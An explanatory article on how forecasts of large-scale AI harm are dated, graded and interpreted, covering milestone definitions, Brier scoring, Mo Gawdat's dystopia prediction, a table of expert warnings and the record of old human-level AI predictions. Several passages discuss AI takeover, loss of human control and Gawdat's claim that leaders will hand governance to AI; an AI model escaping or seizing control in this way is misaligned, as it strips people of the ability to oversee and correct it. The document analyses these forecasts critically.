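# Forecasts of when AI will cause large-scale harm: how the dates are reached, how much confidence they can bear, and how past predictions have fared

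## What a dated forecast of AI harm says

A dated forecast is a statement that a defined event will happen by, in or after a given time, with a probability that the forecaster states or implies. Researchers, executives and commentators have made many such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). A good number concern large-scale harm, meaning harm to very many people or to a whole society, from mass unemployment to human extinction. Some forecasters reach their dates with statistical models and others by judgment alone, and forecasts that give the same year can have little else in common.

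Forecasts about 2027, for example, predict different things. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. Six days later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told a podcaster that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year, almost all of which falls in 2027, was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects a dystopia to begin in 2027 and last 12 to 15 years, according to Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*.

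Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will gain a certain ability, Christiano forecasts when humans will lose control, and Gawdat forecasts a long decline in social life that he blames on how people use AI. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a company could build an AI that does research in 2027 and keep it under control for decades, and social life could get worse with only the AI systems that already exist.

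### From ability to harm

The date in a forecast of AI harm can refer to one of several events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, separate the date when an AI ability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, from the date when people use it widely. The effects on jobs, productivity or security become large enough to measure at a still later date.

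Forecasts of harm need two more dates, the point of no return and visible harm, which both appear in a longer list of milestones in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). After the point of no return, human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things turn out. Visible harm, such as an open takeover or mass death, may come only later. The full sequence is therefore ability, use, an effect in the world, the point of no return, and visible harm.

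Estimates differ on how long AI's effects will lag behind its capabilities. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Very capable AI might also speed up its own adoption. If the lag is long, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

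Not every harm depends on every link. An AI system could in principle escape human control inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it, whereas mass unemployment requires employers to adopt AI widely.

Even careful forecasters combine dates for different events. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a year-by-year history of when its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The entry for November 2020 is a 50% chance of the point of no return by 2030. The entry for November 2023 gives a date for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The same graph shows both, although the point of no return could come before AI can automate those jobs, or years after.

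The harms at the end of the chain differ as much as the links do:

- **Mass death** needs a number. "Catastrophe" could cover ten thousand deaths or a billion, and extinction means the death of everyone.
- **Loss of human control**, or AI takeover, means that AI systems hold power over the future and people cannot take it back. It need not involve any deaths at first.
- **Mass unemployment** shows up in official statistics, but someone then has to work out how much of it AI caused.
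- **Failure of vital systems** means that power, water, payments or hospitals stop working for a large population. It could last hours or months, so a forecast needs a duration as well as a size.

Gawdat's dystopia, in which freedom, human connection and accountability erode, doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It is still a harm to a whole society, but it is much harder to set a threshold for.

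### Terms for ability and speed

Most modeling work dates the first link, ability, and uses its own terms for how capable AI is. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder (AC) as AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on it than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks.

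The AC and SAR definitions depend on a choice that no company is likely to face. This makes them clear in principle but hard to check, since an outsider would have to guess what the company would prefer.

Forecasters expect the later milestones to follow quickly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs. Mowshowitz points out that this process has no single starting moment, though one can still speak of a time when it has clearly begun in earnest.

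The forecasting models use three measurements. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The nonprofit evaluator METR publishes the best-known figures. A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, so a one-hour time horizon that doubles every four months becomes eight hours after a year. Uplift is how many times faster people work, or research advances, because of AI.

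Uplift can mean a gain in employees' productivity or a faster pace of overall progress, and the two are easy to confuse. If AI doubled every programmer's speed, research would speed up by less than that, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress much more significant than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that time horizons are similarly hard to match to milestones, since it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.

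### One year, or a spread of years

A forecaster who names a year usually thinks the event could happen in other years too. This belief is better described as a probability distribution, which spreads a total of 100% over all the times when the event might happen. The forecaster may start with a base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened, and then adjust it for trends and other evidence.

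The table gives an invented distribution, drawn up at the end of 2026, for the arrival of some AI milestone.

| Period of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 | 7% | 60% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% (4% a year) | 80% |
| 2037–2046 | 10% (1% a year) | 90% |
| 2047–2066 | 10% (0.5% a year) | 100% |

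The modal, or most likely, year is 2027. The median date falls in 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, which averages all the years weighted by their probability, is about 2034 because the few late decades raise it considerably. A forecaster who gives even 5% to "never" still has a median date but no mean. One person can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is an 80% chance the event will not happen in 2027.

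Probability distributions for AI milestones tend to have a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this is partly because growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows in later years, so if a milestone is not reached soon, each later year adds less progress towards it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast for 2027, tells a detailed story in which superintelligence arrives in December of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode) and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the group, described the year the same way in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026). When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

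In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, and the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year, 2027, with new medians or similar figures. If 2027 is taken to mean the middle of that year, comparing it with the new median suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half. The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues also describe the revision as a shift from about 2027 to about 2030.

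### Forecasts with an "if"

Many forecasts of AI harm are conditional. They give a probability assuming that something else does or does not happen, so a headline that omits the assumption changes the forecast. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown." Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions."

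Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.45.

The milestone is "likely in 2027" if the condition holds, but slightly less likely than not when the forecast doesn't assume it. Christiano also estimated the chance of a takeover within a year at about 10% overall, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions.

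If the condition isn't met, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong. That is reasonable, but the result can then depend on how someone interprets a word such as "substantial." A two-month delay at one company might or might not count, and a forecaster who decides afterward can use the condition to excuse a bad prediction. Conditional forecasts can also help officials assess policies. Sarma and colleagues argue that a single estimate of 20% tells an official little about whether a given policy would change the odds, while a pair of forecasts, one with the policy and one without, addresses that question.

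### How to grade a forecast

Grading a forecast starts with resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether it came true. The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first defines that phrase precisely enough to check, then gives the prediction a probability of about 6%. But a question precise enough to check is usually narrower than what people care about.

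When forecasters agree on the event and the deadline, they can express their disagreement as a difference in probability. Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil debated how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI self-improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

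The Brier score grades such numbers. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. For Erdil's 20%:

event happens: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64; event does not happen: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

Kokotajlo would score below 0.25 if the event happens and above 0.25 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by giving that answer every time.

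A single score shows little about a forecaster's skill. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can only be measured over many forecasts. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. No such record exists for the arrival of AGI, which would happen only once and has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to forecasts of AGI.

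Small probabilities of disaster are especially hard to test. If one person puts the chance of an AI takeover in a given year at 10% and another puts it at 1%, their chances of a year without one are 90% and 99%. A year without a takeover favors the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is far too little to settle the disagreement.

### Why harm is harder to grade than ability

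Testers can check a forecast that AI will have a certain ability by trying the system. Publishing the forecast may still affect whether it comes true, because optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into a field. Gordon Moore said that Moore's law, his own forecast about computer chips, had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A forecast of harm can turn out wrong because people acted on it. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast together with a call to pause or slow frontier AI development, and Jurkovic wrote to argue for the same thing. If companies did pause, the milestone would miss its forecast date and the warning would have succeeded. Someone in 2028 who knew only that nothing terrible had happened could not tell whether the warning had worked, the danger had never been real, or a real danger had happened not to materialize. Forecasters could also claim that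 a warning worked to excuse a failed prediction. To deserve credit, they should be able to name the action that prevented the harm and show that it was big enough to matter, preferably having said beforehand what would count.

Forecasts of the point of no return have a different problem, because people might pass that point without noticing. Someone who predicted 2030 could be right, yet graders in 2031 could see a fairly normal world and mark the forecast wrong.

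Extinction forecasts can't be meaningfully graded by their outcomes. If extinction happens, nobody is left to score the forecast, so every forecast that gets scored is one where extinction didn't happen. A forecast of 0% therefore always gets the best Brier score, whether the danger was negligible or the survivors were lucky. Graders have to check the earlier steps in the forecast instead: whether the predicted abilities arrived, who used them, and what smaller harms followed.

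## Turning a public warning into a claim that can be checked

People who warn about AI in interviews or on social media seldom supply resolution criteria, so anyone who wants to check a warning has to write them. The checker should start with the speaker's own words, because headlines tend to drop a "could" or round a range to a single number. The next step is to record the event, the date, the probability, any conditions, and the reasons the speaker gave. If the speaker gave no probability, the checker should leave that entry blank, because filling it in would create a forecast the speaker never made.

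Some claims need little work before they can be checked. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A checker would only need to settle whether "by 2027" includes 2027. But the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so a bet on job losses by the end of 2027 would test a different claim.

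### What Mo Gawdat predicted

Mo Gawdat's warning takes far more work to turn into a claim that can be checked. Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious long-term projects, made the prediction on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in August 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He used to think that people could still change course, but now saw "no escaping" a short-term dystopia. When the host, Steven Bartlett, asked how long it would last, Gawdat replied, "I count it exactly as 12 to 15 years." He said that signs had appeared in 2024 and would escalate in 2026, and that "a clear slip" would follow in 2027.

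The predicted event is hard to define. Gawdat first described a dystopia as adverse circumstances that might escalate beyond people's control, then accepted Bartlett's much harsher definition of a terrible society of fear, control or suffering. His list of what would change covers freedom, accountability, human connection, equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power.

Gawdat gave no probability. "No escaping" sounds close to certainty, but in the same interview Gawdat was "not sure about anything", called people who claim to predict the future arrogant, and hoped to be wrong. The conditions are also unclear. Gawdat thought people were completely able to change the outcome and doubted only that they had the awareness to do it. The warning is probably best read as a conditional forecast that the dystopia will come unless people change how they use AI.

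That condition matters because Gawdat blames people for the dystopia and expects AI to end it. In his view, every technology magnifies human abilities, and AI will magnify "the evil that men can do". He expects employers to use AI to replace workers, because he thinks capitalism depends on paying people less than their work sells for. He also expects cheap weapons, such as a $3,000 drone that can threaten a warship, to frighten those in power into more surveillance and control, and lenders and arms makers to keep profiting from war.

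Gawdat drew some of his evidence from his own startup, Emma.love, which uses AI to help people find relationships. It had two engineers and "a lot of AIs" doing work that he said would once have taken 350 developers. He also cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer code, and world military spending of $2.71 trillion in 2024. He described call centers cutting from 2,000 agents to 1,800, but admitted he had made the number up. These examples make some of the pressures plausible, but none of them supports the choice of 2027 as the date.

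Gizmodo added evidence that Gawdat hadn't given, including an estimate by the analytics firm TRM Labs that crypto scams had risen 456% in a year because of deepfakes. Other retellings changed the claim. The podcast's own blurb for *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI* (The Diary Of CEO, 2025) said AI would "cause global collapse" and start a "15-year dystopia". It left out the shorter end of the range and the human cause. Burleigh (2025), in *AI is gutting workforces*, kept the human cause but placed Gawdat among leaders who expect a jobs "armageddon" within 5 to 15 years, a range that does not appear in the interview.

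In June 2026, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Ex-Google X Executive Warns of Imminent Global Disruption from AI*, reported that Gawdat had warned AGI could arrive by 2027. The monitor classified the warning as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. On the podcast, Gawdat had said AGI would arrive in 2026 at the latest, and later in the same conversation he had said that, by his own standard, it already had.

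In September Gawdat told a conference in Barcelona that the world would be unrecognizable by the end of 2027, according to a Greek report by Βλαχάκης (2026), *Mo Gawdat*. Gawdat conceded that jobs were not disappearing as headlines claimed. AI had mainly replaced call-center workers, and several companies that tried this had lost money and customers and brought people back. Gawdat attributed the gap to a delay of about a year between what insiders can do with AI and what everyone else can, and expected an "agentic explosion" within a year at most. An unrecognizable world could be a better one, so this second forecast can't substitute for the first.

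### Questions that could settle it

The following questions can be used to check parts of Gawdat's August 2025 warning. He didn't set the thresholds and could fairly object to them, so ideally the checker would ask him to agree to them first.

1. **Unemployment:** Will the US unemployment rate in the last quarter of 2027 be at least 1.5 percentage points higher than in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics?
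2. **Wealth:** Will the richest 1% of US households hold a share of household wealth at least two percentage points larger at the end of 2029 than at the end of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve?
3. **Surveillance and freedom:** Will more than half of the countries in Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom score lower in 2028 than in 2027?
4. **War:** Will world military spending rise by at least 10% after inflation between 2026 and 2027, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute?
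5. **The way out:** By the end of 2042, will any G20 government have given an AI system final authority over its budget or its armed forces, in the view of three judges chosen in advance?

The first four questions test whether the dystopia has started, and the fifth tests Gawdat's prediction of how it will end. The checker should also decide beforehand how many "yes" answers count as a clear slip. Otherwise, supporters and critics could each cite only the indicators that favor their side.

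A "yes" would not show that AI was responsible. An ordinary recession raises unemployment, and a rising stock market raises the wealth share of the rich. Freedom House's scores cover censorship as well as surveillance, so they could fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. For the first question, the checker could also require unemployment to rise faster in occupations where AI can do much of the work than in others.

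One of Gawdat's predictions can be checked almost as he stated it. He guaranteed that AI investments would make someone a trillionaire before 2030, and published lists of the richest people can show whether anyone's fortune gets that large. But the prediction is a poor test of whether a dystopia has arrived, since rising share prices alone could create a trillionaire while most people's lives improved.

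Gawdat gave no probability, so his grade depends heavily on the one the checker assigns. If no slip comes, his Brier score is 0.98 (0.99²) when the checker reads "no escaping" as 99%, and 0.49 when the checker reads it as 70%. The checker's reading accounts for the entire difference, which is a good reason to report the answers to the questions and leave out the score.

Other parts of the warning can't be graded. Gawdat set no threshold for what counts as a "sign", and he had already seen some in 2024, so almost any bad news from 2026 would count. There is also no agreed measure of change in how people define reality or human connection. Surveys could track loneliness or trust in the news, but Gawdat could reasonably say that they don't measure what he meant.

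### Where the 12 to 15 years come from

Gawdat never explains how he arrived at the length of the dystopia. When Bartlett asked "Why?" straight after hearing the dates, Gawdat talked about money, lending and the replacement of old weapons. That might explain why wars happen, but not why a dystopia would last 12 years rather than 5 or 40.

The dates also shift within the interview. Gawdat first called the dystopia "the next 12 to 15 years" and said it had already started, which would put its end between 2037 and 2040. Counting from the slip in 2027 would move the end to between 2039 and 2042. Later, Gawdat expected a "total utopia" in 10 to 15 years, or between 2035 and 2040. If the dystopia is counted from 2027, the earliest date for the utopia falls four years before the earliest date for the dystopia's end.

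Gawdat says the dystopia will end after rivalry forces leaders to hand their decisions to AI, because any country that refuses will fall behind one that accepts. He argues that the AI will then rule well because more intelligent beings waste less, and killing people or destroying ecosystems is wasteful. To derive how long the dystopia will last from this argument, he would need to estimate when AI will be able to govern and how long leaders will resist, but he gives neither estimate in the interview.

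The argument that AI would rule well is also weak. Bartlett objected that an AI devoted to efficiency might not want people to have children or use health services. Gawdat answered that life creates abundance through more life, as more deer support more tigers. This analogy from ecology doesn't show that an AI would value people. If the argument fails, the handover might not end the dystopia. The 12 to 15 years are best treated as Gawdat's intuition, and a three-year range is much too narrow for an intuition about the 2040s.

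### Other warnings with dates

Gawdat's warning is one of several dated warnings from well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, discussed the risk of extinction on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned about jobs in an interview with the news site Axios in May 2025. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes posts by Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, and by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Mowshowitz's summary of Paul Christiano's warning appears below, next to the estimate Christiano gave in his own interview.

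| Speaker | Wording | Event | Chance and deadline | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | "10% to 20%" | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% within 30 years | Analogy |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" (Axios's paraphrase) | Job losses, with unemployment of 10–20% | No probability; one to five years | Inside knowledge and trend |
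| Gawdat, August 2025 | "a clear slip in 27" | A dystopia of 12 to 15 years | No probability; begins in 2027 | Analogy and intuition |
| Hubinger, 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | More than 10% by about 2036 | None in the quoted words |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" | Misaligned AI prevents normal life | About 20% within a year | Model and judgment |
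| Christiano, November 2026 | "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months" (Mowshowitz's summary) | AI takeover | About 10% within a year | Trend and judgment |

Gawdat is the only one in the table who clearly expects the event to happen. Shlegeris thinks there is about an 80% chance that it won't happen within the year, and Christiano puts that chance at about 90%. A headline such as "Expert predicts AI takeover within a year" would reverse Christiano's view. Mowshowitz avoids this problem by calling the loss of control of the future during 2027 "a realistic possibility, although unlikely", but he doesn't give a probability.

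Amodei's use of "could" creates a different problem. If entry-level jobs are still plentiful in 2030, he can truthfully reply that he only described a possibility. Since the forecast can't turn out wrong, it deserves little credit if the jobs do disappear. The unemployment range is easier to check, but it still needs a probability.

The forecasts differ in the events they cover as well as in their probabilities. Shlegeris's 20% covers death and enslavement, but also "collateral damage" such as a major war or the release of a bioweapon. Someone could accept that figure and still think extinction within the year very unlikely. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is the probability that everyone dies, and it sets a minimum but no maximum.

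Deadlines matter too. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over thirty years would be about 0.35% a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035.

A 10% chance over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, three times as high. So the low end of Hinton's range and Hubinger's minimum are different forecasts, even though both are 10%. These yearly figures are useful only for comparison, because people who worry about AI usually expect the risk to rise sharply once AI reaches some level of ability.

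The reasons in the last column need different checks. A trend is a measured quantity that the forecaster expects to keep moving in the same way, so a checker can look at the measurements. A model combines several assumptions to produce a date, and other people can change those assumptions to see how the date changes. Shlegeris was responding to the AI Futures Project's modeled dates for AI research ability, but the model doesn't estimate the chance that you will be dead or enslaved, so that part of the 20% rests on judgment.

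Hinton argued by analogy, asking how many cases there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only example he could offer was a baby's influence over its mother. The analogy gives a reason to worry about control, but no reason to expect harm within thirty years in particular. An intuition is the hardest kind of reason to check because the speaker has no steps to show. The best evidence for trusting one is a record of similar judgments that turned out to be right.

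### What insiders know

People inside AI companies can see unreleased models and know how much those models speed up their colleagues' work, while outsiders may learn of a new ability months later. When several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report of November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their internal progress and that people should have believed them sooner. But the forecasters' caution was defensible, because METR had much less to gain than the companies from finding that their models were improving quickly, and so its confirmation added evidence that the companies' own statements couldn't.

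Running a leading AI company helps someone predict what the next model will do much more than whether a hospital will buy it or a court will allow it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, admitted in August 2026 that he had been wrong about how quickly AI would disrupt the economy, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Admits He Was 'Wrong' About AI* (2026). Adoption had been slower than he expected. Inside knowledge therefore deserves most weight in forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and less in forecasts of unemployment.

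Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Gawdat's time at Google X gives him some understanding of how large technology companies make decisions, but a former executive has no special knowledge of the models those companies are building now. His estimate that insiders are a year ahead could be useful if he named particular abilities, because anyone could then check in September 2027 whether ordinary users had access to them.

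### What speakers stand to gain

A speaker's interests can weaken a warning without showing that it is false. Suppose a listener starts by giving some warning a 10% chance of being right. An expert with nothing to gain would issue it 90% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from that expert should raise the listener's estimate to

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.40.

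An executive who profits from the warning might issue it 60% of the time even if it were false. The same calculation then gives about 14%. The executive's warning is much weaker evidence, but hearing it still shouldn't make the listener less worried.

Gawdat suggests a similar approach to judging other people's claims, which is to "follow the money". In September 2026 he argued that talk of AGI mainly serves to support the valuations of companies that need huge sums for infrastructure. The same test applies to Gawdat, who by then had a documentary about to come out and said his startup, Emma.love, was worth $100 million. He was still using the startup as evidence, now claiming that in 2022 it would have needed about 400 engineers and four years. Nobody can check what a company would have needed if it had started at another time, and its founder gains from making the saving look large.

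Lennard (2026) takes the commercial argument further in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Her argument is a reason to care about present harms, but it could be true even if the apocalyptic forecasts were accurate, so it is little help in judging whether a given date is too early.

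Profit doesn't explain every warning from an executive. Wright (2026), in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies*, recalls that shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman said AI could "lead to the end of the world". Altman can't have invented that fear to support OpenAI's present valuation, although someone about to start an AI company already has some reason to make AI sound important. Frightening people can also hurt sales and invite regulation. By August 2026 Altman was complaining that the industry had made AI seem "scary".

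Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers are sincere, but thinks they have so much trouble convincing others of it partly because of their tone. Most people who saw a large chance of extinction next year would be frantic, while these researchers publish careful posts and charts. The sincerity of the protest group Stop AI is easier to believe, since some of its members were arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates. Willingness to go to jail is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still have the date wrong. Wennerberg also suspects that some people who warn of an apocalypse enjoy the idea of one, a motive that disclosing their shareholdings would not reveal.

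Campaigners have a different interest, since a near date makes their cause more urgent. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both want AI development to slow down. But often the belief comes first, and people campaign because the danger worries them. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the interviewer raised the suspicion about motives with David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable. The interviewer held that people who want to give the state sweeping new powers must show that an apocalypse is "plausible rather than merely imaginable". Campaigners can meet that standard only by giving reasons that people outside the campaign can examine, and they need separate reasons for a date such as "within a year".

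## Base rates and the old predictions of human-level AI

After making a claim precise enough to check, a forecaster should look at the historical record before the newest AI systems. A striking new result is easier to remember than seventy years of history, so people who start with the result will probably give it too much weight. How earlier predictions turned out helps show how far to trust expert judgment about dates, and the time people have spent trying to build human-level AI without success gives a starting probability for its arrival. Both concern AI's abilities rather than harm, but many dated warnings about AI takeover or mass unemployment assume that something close to human-level AI comes first.

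### Six well-known predictions

Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and predictions of human-level machines soon followed. People still quote these six.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960, reprinted 1965 | Machines able, "within twenty years", to do "any work that a man can do" | Did not happen by 1985 |
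| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century is "more probable than not" | Did not happen by 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | The general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years" | Did not happen by 1978 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Deadline still ahead |
| Ray Kurzweil | By 2012 | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | Deadline still ahead |
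| Shane Legg | By 2012 | Human-level AI in about 2028 | Deadline still ahead |

Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says Simon's later prediction about "any work" is less sweeping in context. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services and handling rough physical surroundings. But machines fell far short of the ability he described, whether the twenty years are counted from 1960 or from the reprint.

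Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, made several forecasts of human-level AI. In 1959 he guessed that it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989, assuming that it happened within a century. He gave the date as 1978 in a 1962 paper and as "c. 1994 ± 10" in 1970, so his central estimate moved 15 years later between 1959 and 1970. His 1965 forecast is the vaguest about timing, but it includes a rough probability. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, its Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score.

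The remark attributed to Minsky comes from a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and credits Shakey, the robot it was about, with feats far beyond its abilities. Critics of AI forecasts lose little by dropping the quotation, because Minsky certainly wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

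The last three predictions have not yet failed. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. He stood by the same dates in 2010. His forecast is broader than one about AI alone, because he predicted greater-than-human intelligence and allowed for several routes to it, including computer networks and biological improvements to the human brain.

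Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a narrower prediction, that a computer would pass a Turing test, in which it tries to pass for a person in conversation. A computer could do that and still be worse than people at much other work. Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a date for human-level AI itself. All three deadlines will have passed by the end of 2030.

### How common was early optimism?

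The famous failed predictions make the whole field look more optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser puts the peak of excitement about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973, but finds well-informed doubters throughout those years. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel to bet on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

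In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, but the last group was the largest.

Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The collection of predictions he examined had only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders.

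Muehlhauser's review is one person's reading of an incomplete record. Most early AI papers gave no dates, and doubters may have had less reason than optimists to publish any. Muehlhauser also imagined forecasting at the time, and concluded that someone who spent under 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to people such as Simon and Minsky, might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, the same person would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. Muehlhauser admits that hindsight makes this judgment easier.

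### Are the dates always twenty years away?

A larger collection of predictions can show whether forecasters share any habits. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used one that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

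Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. Some forecasters had instead predicted when superintelligence or slightly less than human-level AI would arrive, and he used those dates unchanged. Using single years made the predictions comparable but left out how uncertain each forecaster was.

Of the 95 dates, 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) in that range. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important but is unlikely to embarrass them before their career ends. Armstrong and Sotala considered the experts' figures only weak evidence for this. They were more troubled that experts and non-experts gave such similar dates, and that the 15 predictions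 that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

But the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction. "Expert authority" in that column meant an appeal to unexplained expert judgment, so an expert who gave an argument could count as a non-expert. Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

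Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The share who put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups differ, although the numbers are small. The data can't show whether AGI researchers expect AGI sooner because they know more about it or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work.

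The preference for dates about twenty years away remains after the correction, at least among AGI researchers and futurists. In an edited version of the collection, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people writing before and after 2000 placed human-level AI at similar distances from their own time. The exception is six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the median distance of 30 years. AI Impacts (2015) puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%, or one half to the sixth power.

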